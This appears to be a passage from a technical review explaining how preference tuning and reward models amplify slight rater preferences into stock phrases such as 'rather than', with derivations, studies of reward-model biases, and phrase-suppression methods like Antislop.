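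A preference can also arise by chance. If 100 comparisons differ only in a phrase nobody cares about, the phrase has about an 18% chance of winning at least 55 of them. A reward model doesn't tally phrases one by one, but with hundreds of phrases in the data it could easily learn a few preferences that no rater has.

### From rewards to habits

RLHF looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

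where the KL divergence uses natural logarithms and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Let *a* be the probability that the reference model uses phrase A rather than B, and *x* the probability that the tuned model does. Leaving out a constant, the objective is

*x* × *g* − β × [*x* ln(*x* ÷ *a*) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*) ÷ (1 − *a*))]

Setting its derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives

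ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*)) = ln(*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)) + *g* ÷ β

So training multiplies the odds of the phrase, *a* ÷ (1 − *a*), by exp(*g* ÷ β). The same reasoning works for any number of possible responses *y*:

tuned probability of *y* ∝ reference probability of *y* × exp(*r*(*y*) ÷ β)

With a gap of 0.20 and a β of 0.1, the odds rise 7.4-fold, which takes a phrase from 50% to 88%. These are the shares for other values:

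| Raters who prefer the phrase | Share before | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 50% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 51% | 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |
| 55% | 10% | 45% | 86% | over 99.9% |

The penalty doesn't prevent the move from 50% to 88% because it is smaller than the gain in reward. With β at 0.1, the move adds about 0.077 to the average reward, and the penalty is about 0.033.

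A β of 1 would solve this problem, since a phrase that starts at 50% would end at 55%, the share of raters who prefer it. But it would also make training very weak. If 80% of raters preferred a correct answer to a wrong one, and the reference model gave both equally often, the tuned model would still give the wrong one 20% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. Values that low remove bad answers, but they amplify trivial preferences just as strongly. These numbers assume rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale. If a developer multiplies all rewards by ten, a β of 0.1 has the same effect as a β of 0.01 on the original scale.

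### Proofs of collapse

For a choice between two responses, Slocum and colleagues state that a response's probability under the best policy is proportional to its reference probability times *p*^(1/β), where *p* is the share of raters who prefer it. With an 80% majority, β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the model gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. The result also applies to DPO, because DPO has the same optimum. An earlier paper, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), calls the extreme case "preference collapse".

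A model will nearly always pick the same one of two synonyms, as Slocum and colleagues predict, only if the preference is large enough relative to β. If the preference is even, the original ratio between the two words doesn't change. When β is 0.1, a 51% preference for a word raises its probability only from 50% to 60%.

Their version for many responses replaces *p* with the share of raters who like a response best. Suppose eight openings start out equally common, and 16% of raters like one best while 12% favour each of the others. With β at 0.1, the favourite ends up beginning 72% of the answers. The effective number of openings falls from 8 to about 3.1, although the raters' choices are almost evenly spread.

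GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that training should produce such a collapse if it works perfectly. They use a β of 0.001 as a common setting in reinforcement learning. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two equally likely responses more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

They also work out when two responses become equally probable. For a phrase competing with one alternative, this happens when

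*g* = β × ln((1 − *a*) ÷ *a*)

A phrase that the reference model uses 1% of the time therefore rises to 50% after tuning if 61% of raters prefer it and β is 0.1. If β is 0.01, only 51.1% of raters need to prefer it.

The penalty keeps the probability of every response that the reference model allows above zero, but this makes little practical difference. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on models that score reasoning steps, derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse because these probabilities never reach zero. Yet in the example with a 55% preference and a β of 0.01, the losing phrase has a probability of only about one in 500 million.

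### When equally good phrases compete

If two responses have the same reward, the optimum keeps their probabilities in the original ratio, whatever the value of β. But training may not reach that optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to answer with either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the runs with the standard objective, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Any run that settled on 2 had missed the optimum, which would have kept 1 more likely than 2.

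Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. In their analysis, the push that training gives to an outcome is

push = probability of the outcome × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model uses two good openings 40% and 20% of the time, each with a reward of 1, and a bad opening 40% of the time, with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.6, so the pushes toward the good openings are 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16 and 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.08. The more common opening's lead over the equally good one grows, and its next push is again the larger of the two.

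Sinha and colleagues' analysis shows that a phrase can gain on its rivals without anyone preferring it, particularly when the KL penalty is weak. They also conclude that collapse is inevitable even with the penalty, but their proof covers only the average reward, and the penalty adds a force that pulls the ratio back. The pushes also shrink as the bad opening disappears, and would be zero if all the openings had the same reward.

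### No charge for repetition

The training objective averages over prompts, and each answer contributes its own reward minus its own penalty. A phrase that adds 0.2 to the reward would add as much in the thousandth answer as in the first. Zamaraeva and colleagues' conjecture that a rater can't register the harm of repetition therefore applies to the whole training process, since even a perfect judge of single answers couldn't reflect that harm in its scores.

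Suppose readers like a phrase less the more often they see it, so that its value in each answer that contains it is 0.2 − 0.4*s*, where *s* is the share of answers that contain it. The average benefit across all answers is then *s* × (0.2 − 0.4*s*), which peaks at 0.025 when a quarter of the answers contain the phrase. When 88% do, the average benefit is −0.13, so readers would be better off if the model never used the phrase. A reward model trained on single answers would learn the 0.2 but not the 0.4*s*.

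The KL penalty doesn't account for how often a phrase recurs across answers, because it compares the tuned model with the reference model one prompt at a time. The penalty for using a phrase more often than the reference model does is the same no matter how many other answers contain it, and there is no penalty for keeping a phrase that the reference model already uses in every answer. Raters who work through hundreds of comparisons might grow tired of a phrase, but the reward model would learn only the average of their early and late judgments.

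A slight preference affects the most answers when the phrase fits any subject. Raters may like the name Dr. Amelia, but it can gain reward only in stories that need a doctor, while "It is important to note that" can gain the same reward in answers about recipes, tides and tax. If the reward gap is 0.20 for each of these prompts and β is 0.1, the phrase's odds rise 7.4-fold in every case, so it recurs more often across prompts.

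Habits can also spread to prompts where they earn no reward, because the same network produces every response. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. A "Nerdy" personality that users could choose produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. The reward designed for that personality tended to score outputs that mentioned the creatures higher than outputs that didn't in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it.

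This is good evidence that rewarded wording spreads, but weaker evidence that a slight preference is enough to make it spread. The 76.2% measures how consistent the preference was, not how large, and OpenAI describes the rewards for creature metaphors as particularly high.

### A taste for the familiar

Raters may also prefer familiar text in general. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They base the idea on psychological research suggesting that people like what they have met before, and tend to judge easily processed text as truer and better. Their model of the reward is

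reward = true usefulness + α × ln(reference probability)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

tuned probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness ÷ β)

Among equally useful responses, the common ones therefore gain and the rare ones lose, much as they would at a lower temperature.

To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to score a response as more helpful when a base model gave it a higher probability. Each standard deviation of difference in probability raised the odds of the more probable response being rated more helpful by a factor of 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the base model. But equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or organisation,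 and a clear answer may also be more predictable, so the result doesn't isolate a preference for familiar text.

In another test, five base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred response in 51.6–61.7% of pairs, across four preference datasets. With 2,500 pairs per dataset, the lowest figure could be due to chance, but most could not. GPT-4 judged the responses in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so human psychology can't be the whole explanation. A larger dataset wouldn't remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve it.

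The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7, and a phrase's share of uses would rise from 60% to 94%. But the estimate is based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. For responses of 200 tokens, the matching α is 0.57 ÷ 200, so the exponent is only about 1.03 and the share would stay at about 60%. With β at 0.01, it would reach about 63%.

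Typicality bias also can't explain every stock phrase. It makes common wording more common, so it might contribute to the overuse of "one of the most", which people also use a lot. But "a testament to the" is rare in base models, so the bias would make it rarer. The bias could contribute to its overuse only if SFT had already made the phrase common, since the reference model in preference tuning is usually the SFT checkpoint.

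### Where the derivation falls short

Raters compare whole responses, which differ in many ways at once. Suppose a phrase adds δ to the reward and everything else about the response contributes *q*. The odds that a tuned answer contains the phrase are then

odds after = odds before × exp(δ ÷ β) × *M*

where *M* is the average of exp(*q* ÷ β) over the reference model's answers with the phrase, divided by the same average over its answers without it. If the two sets of answers are equally good, *M* is 1 and the simple result holds. If answers with the phrase happen to be better for other reasons, the phrase becomes more common even when δ is zero. For example, a careful answer may be more likely to contain "it is important to note that", and raters may reward the care while ignoring the phrase.

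Real training also usually stops before the optimum. If it covers only half the distance on the log-odds scale, a phrase that would reach 88% at the optimum reaches 73%. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that some models are even more varied than the human data they should match.

The proofs concern the probabilities of whole responses, so they don't imply that wording becomes more repetitive. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a chat model with a reward model and two standard algorithms, variety in meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19, but variety in word sequences rose from 0.41 to about 0.50. Karouzos and colleagues found the same pattern in Olmo 3.

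SFT can also create a habit without a reward. A phrase that appears in 70% of the demonstrations will tend to appear in about 70% of the model's answers to similar prompts.

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found that a model's answers to different prompts collapse into nearly the same distribution at SFT, even for choices as arbitrary as a random digit. They gave OLMo 2 7B, Tülu 3 8B and their earlier checkpoints 15 such tasks, each with 100 different lead-ins, such as "drum roll... your lucky number is:". The base models' most likely numbers depended heavily on the lead-in. After SFT, the lead-in made little difference, and the distribution closely matched one that the base model had already produced with a particular lead-in. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly made the most likely numbers in that distribution even more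 likely. By the end of training, those numbers had 43% more probability than in the base model for OLMo 2 and 28% more for Tülu 3.

The later stages reweighted what the reference model already did, roughly as the formula for the optimum would suggest, but the largest change came before any preference training. The evidence is mixed, since *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Liu's study used factual questions and measured meaning, so the task may explain the difference. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models told to choose evenly among options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. Raters have little reason to favour one such option, so their preferences alone do not easily explain the result.

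Rewards and demonstrations can also reinforce each other. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data for GPT-5.5. It explains that developers reuse outputs from reinforcement learning as demonstrations, so a rewarded phrase can reach the next model through SFT.

### What a bundle count should find

Each explanation predicts a different pattern across checkpoints:

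| Cause | Which bundles become more common | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Raters like the phrase | The phrase, by a similar factor for unrelated prompts, even if it was rare before | Preference tuning |
| The phrase accompanies good answers | The phrase, mainly for prompts where answers containing it are better | Preference tuning |
| Raters like familiar text | Bundles that were already common, while rare ones become rarer | Preference tuning |
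| Common options get larger pushes | One of several equally good bundles, perhaps a different one if training is repeated | Reinforcement learning |
| Demonstrations contain the phrase | Bundles common in the demonstrations, at about the same rate | SFT |

A liking for specific phrases and a general taste for familiar text would both appear during preference tuning, but a researcher could separate them with many pairs of interchangeable phrases. If both operate, and training reaches the optimum, then for each pair

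log odds after = (1 + α ÷ β) × log odds before + *g* ÷ β

where *g* is now the gap in reward apart from familiarity. Plotting the log odds after DPO against those after SFT would give a slope of about 1 if only specific preferences mattered and these were unrelated to how common a phrase already was. A general taste for the familiar would make the slope steeper. Chance errors in the SFT counts would flatten it, so each phrase would need enough occurrences to give a reliable estimate.

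## What do stock phrases reveal about a reward model?

Overuse of a phrase suggests that a reward model favours it but doesn't prove it, because pretraining, demonstrations and prompts can also make a phrase more common. The most thorough attempt to trace a phrase to its source concerns "rather than". Raters slightly preferred answers that contained it, and reward models scored answers higher for containing it. But the one model that researchers followed through preference tuning didn't clearly use the phrase more afterwards.

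### "Rather than" in research papers

"Rather than" is too short to be a lexical bundle, but "X rather than Y" is a phrase frame. Zamaraeva and colleagues counted "rather than" in two sets of natural language processing papers: 4,744 from 2019 in the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and 1,821 in ACL style posted on arXiv in 2026. Its frequency rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993 occurrences per 1,000 words, and the share of papers containing it rose from 36% to 94%. It appears 69 times in one 2026 paper, about once every 170 words.

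Research topics also changed over those seven years, and some topics may need more contrasts. But the team also had language models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, which keeps the topic the same. GPT-4o then reviewed each draft, and the model that had written it produced a revised version. These are the rates per 1,000 words for 200 papers from 2019:

| | "Rather than", draft | "Rather than", revised | "X, not Y", draft | "X, not Y", revised |
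|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.11 | | 0.04 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 1.98 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 1.84 | 1.23 | 1.77 |

GPT-6-sol used "rather than" 18 times as often as people writing on the same subjects. Three recent Claude models used it 0.72 to 0.89 times per 1,000 words in a smaller sample of these papers, so frequent use of the phrase isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

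When GPT-6-sol revised its drafts, it used "rather than" less but "X, not Y" more. The two together rose from 3.21 to 3.61 per 1,000 words, so someone who counted only "rather than" would wrongly conclude that revision had made these contrasts less common. Claude Opus 5.5 also added "X, not Y" in revision, but mostly not by swapping it for "rather than". Only 21 of the 92 sentences from which it removed "rather than" gained another form of contrast, and most of the new contrasts were in new sentences.

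Two coauthors also read 1,000 human-signed uses without knowing their source and marked the annoying ones. One marked 1.6% of the 2019 uses and 11.5% of a random sample from 2026. The other marked none from 2019 and 8.3% of the 2026 sample. Only 19 of the 138 uses that annoyed either reader annoyed both. Because a 2026 paper contains the phrase eight times on average, the team estimates that about half of these papers contain a use that would annoy a given one of the two readers.

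Many of the new uses are what the paper calls disavowals, which were rare before. A disavowal limits a claim about the author's own work, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". Two language models classified samples of the uses. There were no uses that both models labelled a disavowal among the 90 from 2019, but they agreed on that label for 28% of those by GPT-5.6-sol. In one set of about 400 uses, the first reader found 52% of disavowals and 9% of other uses annoying. For the second reader, the figures were 21% and 5%. A plain count doesn't separate disavowals from ordinary technical choices, so part of the change appears only when uses are classified by function.

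### Working backwards from a phrase

At its optimum, preference tuning multiplies the odds of a phrase by exp(δ ÷ β) × *M*, where δ is the reward for the phrase itself, β the strength of the KL penalty and *M* the effect of everything else about the answers that contain it. Solving for δ gives

δ = β × [ln(odds after ÷ odds before) − ln *M*]

Someone who has only the finished model's output doesn't know β, *M* or the odds before preference tuning, so many different rewards could explain that output.

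Juzek and Ward's *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continued 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words in the base model to 51.4 in the tuned one, about 84-fold by their calculation. If preference tuning caused the whole rise, *M* was 1 and β was 0.1, δ would be 0.44, which corresponds to 61% of raters preferring the word. If β was 0.01 instead, 51% would be enough. If SFT caused the whole rise, raters needn't have preferred the word at all.

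Pretraining is another possible source, especially for newer models. GPT-4o used "rather than" no more often than human authors did in 2019, while GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol used it far more often. Their developers may have changed the reward, but the later models could also have learned the phrase from newer web text and demonstrations, which probably contain more chatbot prose.

The prompt can also affect how often these phrases appear. The makers of the UltraFeedback preference dataset added a randomly chosen instruction to each prompt when they collected responses. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that, compared with an instruction to be helpful, an instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%, and lowered the odds of "not only X but Y" by 32%. Because the instructions were assigned at random, this is good evidence of a causal effect, though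 a small one, in models from 2023. A critical review may have a similar effect. Disavowals made up 6% of GPT-6-sol's uses in first drafts and 26% in revisions, perhaps because the model was responding to complaints that it had claimed too much.

Four tests can help to separate these sources:

| Test | Comparison | Result if the reward is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Preferred and rejected responses | The phrase is more common in preferred responses |
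| Minimal pairs | The same text with the phrase and with a substitute of equal length | The reward model scores the phrase higher |
| Checkpoints | The same prompts before and after each stage | The phrase becomes more common during preference tuning |
| Retraining | The same training with and without the preference | The rise disappears or shrinks |

The order of these tests matters because each one addresses a limitation of the one before. Preference data can't separate the effect of a phrase from the quality of the answers that contain it. Minimal pairs isolate that effect, but they don't show that a language model learned anything from the reward. Comparing checkpoints shows when the phrase became more common, and retraining tests whether the preference for it caused the increase.

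### Do raters choose answers that contain the phrase?

Zamaraeva and colleagues analysed four public preference datasets. For each form of contrast, they estimated how its presence changed the odds that a response would be preferred, adjusting for length. A value of 1 means no effect. The last column shows how each form's rate in research papers changed between 2019 and 2026, corrected for false search matches.

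| | UltraFeedback (GPT-4 judge) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o judge) | HelpSteer2 (human raters) | HelpSteer3 (human raters) | Change in papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rather than" | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.37 | 1.24 | × 7.4 |
| "X, not Y" | 1.24 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 1.35 | × 10 |
| "Not only X but Y" | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.41 | 1.13 | × 1.5 |
| "Not X but Y" | 0.94 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 1.25 | × 1.9 |
| "Instead of" | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.31 | × 0.6 |

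"Rather than" made a response more likely to win in three of the four datasets, and the effect was largest in the two with human raters. An odds ratio of 1.37 means that a response with the phrase would beat an otherwise equal response without it 58% of the time. With β at 0.1, tuning on this preference could multiply the phrase's odds of appearing by 23. Even Tülu 3's ratio of 1.09 could multiply them by 2.4.

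However, raters' preferences don't match how much each form grew. "Not only X but Y" is the only form that raters favoured in all four datasets, yet it grew far less than "rather than". HelpSteer3's raters favoured "instead of" slightly more than "rather than", but "instead of" became rarer. These datasets may differ from the private ones used to train commercial models, and human authors also edit what models write. Whatever the reason for the mismatch, the odds ratios can't yet predict which phrase models will come to use habitually.

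The paper suggests that raters reward these contrasts because naming a stronger claim and declining to make it is an easy way to look honest and careful. The table doesn't fit this explanation very well. The judges for UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 rated honesty explicitly, yet those two datasets have the weakest preference for "rather than".

The estimates also adjust only for length. A response that says "use butter rather than margarine" may win because its advice is more specific, and the phrase may contribute nothing. Juzek and Ward tried to reduce this problem by having people compare abstracts with the same content. They had Llama write up to 500 versions of each abstract from a list of keywords, then paired a version containing many overused words with one of similar length containing few. They first removed versions with notorious words like "realm", because readers might recognise them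 as signs of AI writing. They chose participants from developing countries where many people use English, because AI companies often recruit raters there.

Across 30 pairs and 4,039 ratings, participants chose the version with more overused words 52.4% of the time. The reported test gives *p* < 0.01, but it treats every rating as independent, even though about 210 people each rated many of the same 30 pairs. The paper's second analysis accounts for these repeated ratings but tests whether the preference differs from zero, when it should be compared with 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a *p* of about 0.13 for a difference from 50%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of a small preference for overused words.

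The comparison is even weaker evidence about particular words, since the two versions differed in several words at once. Participants chose the version with more overused words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", so they don't seem to like the word as much as one might expect from its 84-fold rise. Juzek and Ward think the word may have stood out and put readers off. If so, raters who worked before it became a known sign of AI writing might have reacted differently.

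### Do reward models favour the phrase?

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in only one respect. Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences containing "rather than" from real papers and made two altered versions of each. One left out the "rather than" clause. The other replaced it with a clause of the same length that contained no contrast. They then gave each version to four Skywork reward models as the answer to a request for the next sentence of the paper. These are the average gains in reward:

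| Reward model | Same-length clause, compared with no clause | "Rather than" clause, compared with same-length clause |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.33 | 1.13 |

All four models scored the original sentence higher than the version with the substitute clause. But 54–70% of the total gain came from adding any clause of that length, so a test without the length control would have greatly overestimated the reward for the contrast. For sentences from 2019, only two of the four models scored the original clearly higher.

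The result still doesn't isolate the effect of the words "rather than", because a substitute can change the information as well as the form. For example, the original might be "We trained on real dialogues rather than synthetic ones" and the substitute "We trained on real dialogues collected from several websites". Replacing "rather than" with "instead of" would keep the information and test the phrase itself. The responses were also single sentences, so the clause made up much of each one, and its effect on the score of a full-length answer could be much smaller.

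The reward models' scores may also differ from readers' preferences. For three of the four models, clauses that annoyed the first reader raised the score more than clauses that didn't, even after adjusting for length. With the second reader's labels, there was no reliable difference.

A length control has to suit the kind of text, because the same reward model can favour extra words in one setting and penalise them in another. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested three of the same Skywork models on answers to school mathematics problems. They compared wrong answers with correct ones that averaged either 171 or 477 words. An unbiased model should pick the correct answer equally often at both lengths, but several newer reward models picked it less often when it was long. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove a preference for long answers had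 gone too far. Subtracting a fixed amount of reward per word would therefore be a poor substitute for a matched clause.

Reward models can also learn a preference that people don't share. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions in each pair were GPT-4o rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The four reward models they tested disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average, and more than half the time for jargon and vagueness.

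On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model, so the reward model favoured features that people slightly disliked. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's, which understates the problem because the correlations have opposite signs.

In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data behind these reward models, raters chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. People favoured jargon less in the edited pairs, where little else changed. Raters may therefore have chosen responses with jargon in the training data partly because good answers happened to contain it. If the same is true of "rather than", its overuse is evidence of a shortcut in the reward model, and raters may not like the phrase itself.

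A reward model might also favour a phrase because it is typical of a particular language model. To test for such preferences, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each of 4,800 responses was under ten language models. For each language model, they computed

style score = log-probability per byte under that model − median of the same figure for the other nine

Dividing by the number of bytes makes models with different tokens comparable. A high score means that a response is unusually typical of that one model. The five reward models' scores had an average absolute correlation of only 0.08–0.12 with this measure, but every reward model had an absolute correlation of 0.2–0.4 with some individual language models. By the paper's rough estimate, the style of one such language model accounts for 4–16% of the variation in how the reward model ranks responses.

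This doesn't show that the reward models reward style for its own sake. If Qwen models wrote better answers than others, responses typical of Qwen would deserve higher scores. A better test would be to score the same answer rewritten in different models' styles. Fein and colleagues didn't examine whether language models trained with these reward models adopt the styles that score highly.

### Does preference tuning make the phrase more common?

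Juzek and Ward found 814 words that the tuned Llama model used significantly more often than the base model. The tuned model also used 813 of these words significantly more often than human-written abstracts did. Earlier studies had linked 32 words to AI writing, and the tuned model used 28 of them more than the base model did. This is strong evidence that many overused words became common after pretraining.

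The comparison between the base and tuned models isn't strong evidence that preference tuning caused the word overuse, because the tuned model had also gone through SFT. Juzek and Ward consider SFT an unlikely cause, since they know of no evidence that it contributes to overuse. But in other studies, SFT has caused large changes in language, including more use of the Mandarin "not X, but Y" frame. The word list also includes "radar", which rose 27-fold because the tuned model took up the topic of a few abstracts and the base model didn't. A dispersion rule would probably have excluded it.

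The Tülu 3 8B checkpoints can show what preference tuning added after SFT. Zamaraeva and colleagues had each checkpoint write papers from the same 100 titles and abstracts, then dropped nine sources for which the SFT model had refused or written only a stub. These are the first drafts that contained "rather than", with the rate per 1,000 words in brackets:

| | SFT | DPO | Final (after RLVR) |
|---|---|---|---|
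| From 45 papers of 2019 | 3 (0.04) | 6 (0.09) | 3 (0.04) |
| From 46 papers of 2026 | 11 (0.44) | 12 (0.22) | 13 (0.21) |

The sample shows no sign of a lasting rise but is too small to rule one out. In total, 14 of the 91 SFT papers contain the phrase, compared with 18 of the DPO papers. The odds ratio is about 1.4, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.6 to 2.9 if the papers are independent. That interval includes the 2.4-fold rise that Tülu's preference data could produce with β at 0.1. Tülu 3 is also a weak test of the hypothesis, because its preference data favour "rather than" less than either of the human-rated datasets. A model trained on HelpSteer2 would be a better test.

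Zamaraeva and colleagues describe their evidence for preference tuning as indirect. They conclude that post-training doesn't have to produce a high rate, and they suspect the cause is the particular data and objectives commercial developers use. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without those developers' data and checkpoints. Tülu 3 8B is built on a 2024 model, so its difference from the newer commercial models could come from pretraining or SFT.

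Researchers could learn more from the same checkpoints without generating more papers. Rearranging the formula for DPO's optimum gives an implied reward for any response:

implied reward = β × ln(probability after DPO ÷ probability before DPO) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels when both responses answer the same prompt, so a researcher could take thousands of sentence pairs that differ only in "rather than" and "instead of", and test whether DPO raised the probability of one version more than the other. Every pair would provide a measurement, even if the model rarely writes either phrase on its own. Because training may stop short of the optimum, the results would show what the model learned from the data, which may differ from what the raters preferred.

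### What happens when researchers remove the preference?

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced some broad stylistic preferences in reward models by fine-tuning them on altered response pairs. They started with pairs in which neither response had a given feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. After fine-tuning, the models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, while performance on a general benchmark barely changed.

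The method can also overcorrect. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models hadn't favoured either feature more than people did, so training them to penalise it made them less accurate. For a causal test of a phrase, the altered data should make the reward model neither favour nor penalise it. If the reward model learned to penalise the phrase, a fall in the phrase's use would show that rewards can suppress it, but not that a reward had caused the original habit.

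Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, kept the original preference pairs and changed how much each one counted. They first trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. Then they estimated each pair's susceptibility, which measures how the model's performance would change if that pair had slightly more weight. From these estimates, they calculated new weights that should make the model rely less on style, and trained it again. The table shows its accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the length and formatting of correct and incorrect answers:

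| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Incorrect answer is longer or more heavily formatted | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The gap between the first and last rows shrank from 45 percentage points to 17, so the new model relied much less on style. Its overall accuracy didn't improve, because it lost about as much accuracy when style pointed to the right answer as it gained when style was misleading. Accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points. A more detailed target raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points but lowered it on RewardBench 2 by 4.3.

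The weights can also help researchers find where a preference comes from. The first set of weights made the reward model much worse at judging answers to sensitive but acceptable questions. Wang and colleagues traced most of this decline to a small class of training pairs and confirmed it with an ablation. In principle, researchers could trace a preference for "rather than" the same way by replacing RM-Bench with minimal pairs. They might find that the preference comes mostly from responses that contain the phrase, or from a more general reward for qualified claims.

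Both experiments changed reward models, so neither shows how an assistant's wording would change. To test that, a researcher could give two copies of one SFT checkpoint the same preference tuning, except that one copy's data would contain no preference for "rather than". The researcher could remove that preference by replacing the phrase with "instead of" in a random half of the responses that contain it, adjusting the grammar where necessary, and then weighting the comparisons so that the response with "rather than" wins half the time when only one response contains it. Each version would need several runs with different random seeds, because small differences in training can also change which phrases a model uses most.

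If "rather than" became common only in the copy trained on the original data, preference tuning on those data would be the cause. If it became equally common in both copies, the cause would have to be something they share, such as the SFT checkpoint or the prompts. The researcher should also count "X, not Y" and other contrasts, because training on the altered data might still favor the same kind of contrast in different words. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether raters liked the phrase or only the answers that contained it, since balancing the data removes both influences. To find out, the researcher would need new ratings of pairs that differ only in the phrase.

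## Does suppressing stock phrases restore variety?

Suppressing stock phrases hasn't clearly made models' language more varied. In the most detailed experiment, training removed up to about 90% of a model's overused words and phrases but left the variety of its vocabulary almost unchanged. Methods that change a model's choices more generally produce more varied answers, but the evidence comes only from comparing answers to the same prompt.

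### How Antislop finds overused phrases

*Antislop* describes tools that list a model's overused words and phrases, block them as the model writes, and train the model to avoid them. To make the list, the researchers had each model write 2,000 texts from Reddit creative writing prompts. A program removed function words, counted single words and sequences of two or three words, and calculated

ratio = frequency in the model's text ÷ frequency in human text

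The human text for sequences came from Reddit stories and old books from Project Gutenberg.

To compare 67 models, the researchers listed each model's 120 words, 40 word pairs and 40 triples with the highest ratios. A pattern had to occur in answers to at least three prompts. This mild dispersion rule excludes names repeated within one story. "Voice barely whisper", from "voice barely above a whisper", is on the lists of 68.7% of the models. "Said voice low" is on 61.2%, "air thick scent" on 49.3% and "took deep breath" on 44.8%.

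These percentages show how many models overuse a phrase, not how much each model overuses it. One version of Mistral Small wrote "voice barely whisper" 62 times in answers to 96 prompts. Because the method removes function words, it works better for fiction clichés than for lexical bundles like "as a result of".

### Blocking phrases and training them away

The simplest way to ban a phrase is to block its first token, but this causes collateral damage. If "catatonic" starts with the token "cat", the ban also blocks every other word that starts with that token. The Antislop sampler instead waits until the whole phrase has appeared:

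1. It goes back to the token that started the phrase.
2. It multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10*s*), where *s* is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1.
3. It discards options that are much less likely than the best one and draws again.
4. If the same token comes up again, it lets the phrase through.

Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" has a probability of 0.99. Setting the suppression strength *s* to 0.2 lowers that to 0.0099. The next most likely option, "mural", has a probability of only 0.0005, so the model still writes "tapestry". At full strength, the sampler removed every listed pattern from the output of Gemma 3 12B, and GPT-5 rated the writing slightly higher than before. But the backtracking slowed generation by 69% with 1,000 banned items and 96% with 8,000.

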